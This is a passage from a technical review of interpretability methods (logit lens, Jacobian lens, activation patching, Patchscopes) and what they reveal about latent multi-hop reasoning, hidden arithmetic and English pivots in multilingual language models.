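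The lens results for Gemma only roughly fit the idea that English is a default that gets overridden. When Gemma translated into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to a peak of 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The fall is what we would expect if a default were overridden, but a patch at layer 16 already switches the output to English, when the probability is still very low. The switch may begin as a signal that later layers turn into English words, in which case the lens detects the words but not the signal. The source text was also English, so some of the function words could come from the input.

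A more basic problem with calling the signal a default is that all the donors that switched the output to English came from prompts that called for English. The mean difference shows this most clearly, because subtraction would have removed any English default that the successful and unsuccessful prompts shared at layer 16, yet the remaining vector still switched the output. The patch must have supplied something that the unsuccessful prompts lacked, perhaps just the information that the answer should be in English. A donor with a Russian or Chinese target would be a better test. If its state at layer 16 made a third prompt produce English, that would show an English default in a prompt that never called for English.

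The results for different kinds of word also limit how much a default preference for English can explain. Such a preference should make "the" appear before "le" as readily as "lake" before "lac". But Schut and colleagues rarely saw the English word appear first for articles and prepositions in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. In those two models, English seems tied to words that carry meaning, so a default can't be the main cause. A default could still matter more at the start of an answer, the only position that Qian and Scherrer tested, or in the Gemma models.

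Some of the English in Gemma's readouts probably comes from a general bias toward English, independent of the concept, but no study has measured how much. To measure it, an analyst would need to use prompts without any English and score the correct English word, unrelated English words and English function words at each layer. If the scores for the unrelated words and function words rose in earlier layers than the score for the correct word, this bias would be the natural explanation.

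### Whether the concept or the language comes first

Wendler and colleagues describe a model that processes concepts first and turns to the target language at the end. In the patching results for Llama-2-7B, the output language reached the last position at layer 12 and the concept at about layer 16. Both findings can hold despite the apparent reversal, because the model can represent early that the answer should be in Italian and still produce the word "limone" late.

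The order also depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found that the concept instead arrives before its language when models recall facts. In a translation prompt, the solved examples establish the output language long before the final word appears. A factual question may do less to make the model settle the language early.

The studies of translation disagree about when a model settles on a language other than English. In Llama-2-7B, the Italian signal took effect at layer 12 of 32, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B the choice between closely related languages came at layer 24 of 32. The choice of languages may explain most of this difference. Italian is a well-represented language written in Latin script, and Qian and Scherrer found that German donors worked in Gemma at about the same depth as English ones. Reversing the prompts of Dumas and colleagues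 would test this explanation. If a donor with Chinese as its output language changed an Italian prompt only in the late layers, the two studies would agree. If it also worked at layer 12, the three-stage order might not hold for single-word translation.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* adds evidence on whether a shared space depends on English. The study trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 20% to 90%, and one more model on only the four languages other than English. It split each model's computation into features and measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages. The features were most widely shared in the middle layers of every 12-layer model, including the one trained without English.

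To change the output language, the study set the late-layer features of one language to zero and added those of another, at the values they had on a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose in the ranking, though it usually took further changes to rank it first. This supports the idea that a late step turns shared content into a particular language, which agrees with both patching studies. These models are far smaller than Llama or Gemma, and a 4-layer version showed no such pattern, so the layer depths don't carry over to larger models. But a model trained without any English still developed middle layers shared across languages, so when English appears in the middle layers of a larger model, it is more likely a product of the training data than a requirement for handling several languages.

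## Following a reasoning step that is never written out

On the "fleur" prompt, "flower" translates a word that is already in the text. Other questions require the model to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a lens shows that concept, the readout can't be a repetition of the input or an early version of the output, so these questions test more directly whether a readout reflects a step in the model's computation.

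### Two-step factual questions

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall that his mother was called Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts. If the model takes both steps in order, the bridge should become readable first, at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Attention can then carry the bridge's identity to the last position, where the answer should appear in later layers. But the model could have memorized a direct link between the song and the answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove it took both steps.

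In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with the plain logit lens on Llama-2. They measured the probability of the first token of the bridge's name at the end of the descriptive phrase, then replaced the song with another singer's, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, the token was more probable with the original song in 71% of cases for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model, where chance is 50%.

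A higher score doesn't mean that the name ranked near the top. In the 7B model, the best layer was the last one, where the readout is the model's actual next-word prediction, so "Stevie" could score well there just because a writer might add the singer's name after the phrase.

To test the second step, Yang and colleagues calculated how the output would change if the hidden state were altered slightly to make the bridge more probable. The output moved closer to what the model predicts after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 64% of cases for the 7B model and 61% for the 70B model. Both tests succeeded together in at most 46% of cases for the 7B model, against a chance level of 25%. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds little evidence that the second step depends on the first.

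Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, looked at the last position instead. In Llama-2-7B, the bridge's average probability peaked at an earlier layer than the answer's. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the plot shows the order of the peaks but not how probable the bridge became. When they changed the hidden state to give the bridge's tokens the lowest logit in the vocabulary, the correct answer became less probable. This is good evidence that later layers respond to the bridge's direction, although the change pushes the state away from the bridge rather than just erasing it.

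### Bridges that appear too early for the plain lens

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe the entity it represents. The paper excludes questions that a model could still answer with, for example, either the song's name or the word "singer" removed, because those might not need a bridge.

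Across six models, this method recovered the bridge from the end of the descriptive phrase in 41% to 78% of cases. When Llama-2-7B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer became readable at the last position at layer 16.2 on average. The bridge was not among the plain logit lens's top tokens in the early layers.

Part of this difference may come from the method. Inserting an early state into a new prompt gives the model more layers in which to process it, so Patchscopes can recover an entity that is easy to work out from the original state but not yet represented in it. A later study, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), trained a decoder to describe hidden states in words. It tested the decoder on 500 questions that the model had answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and reports that the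 decoder found the bridge in 73% of them at its best layer, compared with 67% for a probe at its best layer.

Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they identify the bridge too late, after the layers that store the second fact. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt, and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer.

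This supports their explanation, but the success rate counts the best result over many attempts. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and some patches might produce the right answer by chance. Repeating the procedure with states from unrelated questions would show how often this happens. *Patchscopes* (2024) found that inserting states into layers 6 to 16 of Vicuna-13B worked best for two-step questions, which also fits the idea that the second step needs enough remaining layers. However, only 46 of the paper's 1,104 questions met the requirement that the model represent both facts correctly.

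### What the readout shows when the answer is wrong

A wrong answer can come from a missing bridge or from a failure to use it. Li and colleagues sorted the errors in 200 two-step examples and plotted the readout for one example of each type:

| Question | Llama-2-7B's answer | Bridge in the readout | Share of this error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United Kingdom or Italy | Donna Summer never appears | 15% |
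| Head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen | France | France appears, but weakly | 36% |
| Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Los Angeles or New York | United States appears only at the last layer | 14% |
| Home country of the sport that Giorgio Chinaglia played | Italy | association football appears weakly | 12% |

In the last example, the model seems to have linked Chinaglia directly to Italy. The readouts suggest plausible causes, but one plot per error type isn't enough to show that other errors of that type have the same cause.

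The second row shows the most common error, in which the model gives the bridge as the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a possible explanation. In training, the model learns to output "France" and separately learns to recall the head of state from "France". The two uses may require different representations. If so, a bridge could rank first in the readout, because the lens reads the output form, and still be unusable for the second step.

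A recent experiment supports this for facts that researchers add to a model. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on new facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new fact, but many of their wrong answers to two-step questions named the new country instead of its head of state. The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the bridge's position with one from a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the country's name. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how the researchers had added the facts. The same replacement with the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

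The second step therefore worked for many questions once it received the country in a suitable form. This may not explain the errors in Llama-2, because facts learned in pretraining may have better-connected representations.

### Longer chains

The bridge appears before the answer less reliably in longer factual questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps, keeping only those where the model answered both the whole question and each individual step correctly. In Llama-3-8B, the bridge in two-step questions first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the subject of the question, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the last position. With four steps, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

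Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including the answer, and that later layers select among them. A long question may also contain more clues to the answer, which would let the model predict it before working through the chain. In GPT-J, an older model, the first bridge still appeared well before the final answer on four-step questions (layer 5.4 versus layer 9.5), but only 42 of those questions qualified.

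The expected order is easiest to see in models trained for the task. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the plain lens showed the answer's probability starting to rise at layer 6 of a model with a recurrent design. The paper identifies the state at layer 5 as the representation of the bridge. Training on two-step questions probably encourages such a clean sequence, so this result is weak evidence of how often the sequence occurs in general-purpose models.

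### The plain lens on two very large models

The plain lens can still reveal unwritten reasoning steps in much larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about one trillion). They put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. The filler often improved the models' accuracy, apparently because it gave them more positions at which to compute.

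One task was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues applied the plain lens at every layer and filler position and looked only at number tokens. The first atomic number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later, followed by their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both atomic numbers still appeared but their sum didn't, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

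They also developed a procedure that doesn't require knowing the intermediate values in advance. It subtracts the average readout over all examples, to remove tokens that the lens scores highly on every prompt, and combines the scores from all filler positions. The correct intermediate was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples, depending on the model and task. When another language model interpreted the top 50 tokens, it recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediates.

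With a Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3, the atomic numbers and their sum were clearest at the same layers and positions as with the plain logit lens, and the two lenses' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. The plain lens was therefore good enough for these values, which are easy to express as number tokens. The Jacobian lens's advantage on Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't extend to every model and task.

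### Arithmetic while copying a sentence

The clearest examples of a hidden calculation come from prompts that have the model write about something else. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They applied the J-lens at "ook", part of the word "crookedly".

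The first relevant words in the readout were "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers showed "nine", the intermediate value, and then "seven", the result. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. The plain lens also showed "nine" and then "seven", but not the earlier "arithmetic" and "math".

Because of the final switch, a table of readouts from only the last layers would contain no trace of the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues place the start of this output phase at about layer 92, on their scale from 0 to 100.

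The target almost never reached the top of the readout during copying when the prompt didn't mention it. Merely mentioning it put it there on most trials, nearly as often as telling the model to think about it. A concept may therefore appear in the readout because of the prompt's wording, so its appearance isn't good evidence that the model is following an instruction to concentrate.

In a longer calculation, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered with "49", the result of each step appeared in order. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the readout first, at around layer 71. The next value, 42, followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the values affected the calculation at the same depths. Unlike the answer to a four-step factual question, 49 is hard to guess from associations between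 words, which may be why the steps appeared in order.

### Swapping the unspoken concept

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses an intermediate concept by replacing it with another. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider", and the model answered "8". When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6".

Each word has a J-lens vector at each layer, and the swap exchanges the amounts of two such vectors in the hidden state. If $V$ is a matrix with the two vectors as its columns, the new state is

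$$h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $c$ contains the two amounts, and $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which separates the amounts even if the two vectors aren't orthogonal. If "spider" and "ant" were the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional state, the swap would change (3, 0.5, 2) to (0.5, 3, 2). The part of the state outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

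On 50 two-step questions, the model's top prediction after the swap was the answer for the new intermediate in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the plain lens's directions succeeded less often on all three models.

A "spider" vector might also contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap would change the answer even if the model never used the animal. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network. If that swap had worked only through the answer's direction in the vector, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

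#### An English intermediate in a Chinese question

Researchers used the same method to study a language pivot, in which a model passes through English while answering a question in Chinese. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small), Sonnet 4.5 answered "大" (big). Its middle-layer readouts contained the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to "长" (long).

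The output thus depends on directions that the J-lens labels with English words. Without the same swap in a third language, it isn't clear that these directions represent anything specifically English. On this prompt, the plain lens also showed "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer, so the English word doesn't come only from the Jacobian correction.

#### A small part of the vector with most of the effect

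Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of a concept's representation the J-lens captures. They built a vector for each concept from average hidden states, without using the lens. They then approximated each vector as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, 16 in one experiment and 25 in another, and called what was left over the remainder.

In the first experiment, the model had to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five predictions. In the second, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap counted as a success only if the answer that followed from the new intermediate ranked first.

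| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vector's variance in the J-lens component | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with the J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-lens component | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder while the J-lens component stays fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first experiment favors the J-lens by design, since the task is to produce a word and the J-lens vectors are the directions that tend to make the model produce that word. The two-step result is more informative because the model never names the intermediate concept. For example, swapping "China" for "France" has to change the model's answer to a question about the country, which is a different word.

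In that experiment, the remainder alone still changed more than a quarter of the answers. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-lens component at its original value, so the remainder seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into that component.

#### A readable concept that the task doesn't use

The same intervention also shows that a concept can appear in the readouts but have no effect on a task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its readouts whether it had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

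### What a missing readout means

If the expected intermediate doesn't appear, the model may have skipped the step, either by using a shortcut, as Llama-2 seems to have done with Chinaglia, or by recalling the final fact directly. It may also have taken the step in a form that the lens doesn't show.

An experiment on line lengths demonstrates the second possibility. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have had some information about their length. However, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and the model answered "46". Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model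 broke its lines.

The model can therefore use information in one task without the lens showing it, and represent the same information in a form that the lens does show in another task. An analyst who had tested only the continuation might have concluded that the model doesn't track line length.

#### Concepts without a suitable token

A more ordinary reason a concept can be missing from the readout is that the vocabulary has no single token for it. The J-lens showed "blackmail" only in fragments. "Prompt injection", a term for hidden instructions meant to manipulate a model, appeared as two separate words that the reader had to connect. A more abstract concept may raise the scores of many loosely related tokens without putting any of them near the top.

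Interventions can fail for the same reason. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, didn't change the answer, but swapping the template lens's vectors for the full names changed it to "German". A swap can therefore fail because the analyst chose the wrong direction, even if the model uses the concept.

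Numbers are harder to interpret. In another set of tests, swapping countries changed the answers to questions about them in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words at normal strength never changed the answers. The number words were only weakly present in the hidden states before the swap. The model may process small numbers outside the directions that the J-lens reads, or it may represent a number with a different vector from the one for the number's token.

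#### The wrong layer or position

No lens gave meaningful readouts in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Those layers may contain no concepts that the model could name, or they may contain concepts that the lenses can't read. The Patchscopes results on smaller models make the second explanation plausible for at least some bridge concepts.

The result also depends on which token position the analyst reads. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes a question that identifies Plato through his *Republic*. The model cannot infer the author before it has read that title, so the absence of "Plato" at an earlier position is uninformative. An analyst who reads only the last position may also miss a bridge that stays at the end of the descriptive phrase, where later attention heads can use it.

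#### How much of the state a lens leaves out

Even when a lens works well, it reads only a small part of the hidden state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-lens research for general readers, reports that the J-lens captures less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar, formatting and similar routine processing, and in the swap experiments the small J-lens component accounted for most of the effect. But the line-length experiment shows that information outside that component can guide what the model writes.

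If a concept is missing from the readout, an analyst can first give the model the same text with a question that asks for the concept directly. If the model answers correctly but the concept still doesn't appear, the lens probably can't read it there, and a template lens or Patchscopes would be a better choice. If the concept does appear, the lens can read it, and its absence in the original task means the model didn't represent it in that form. To find out whether the model used the information in another form, the analyst would need to train a probe for it and then change the hidden state along the probe's direction.
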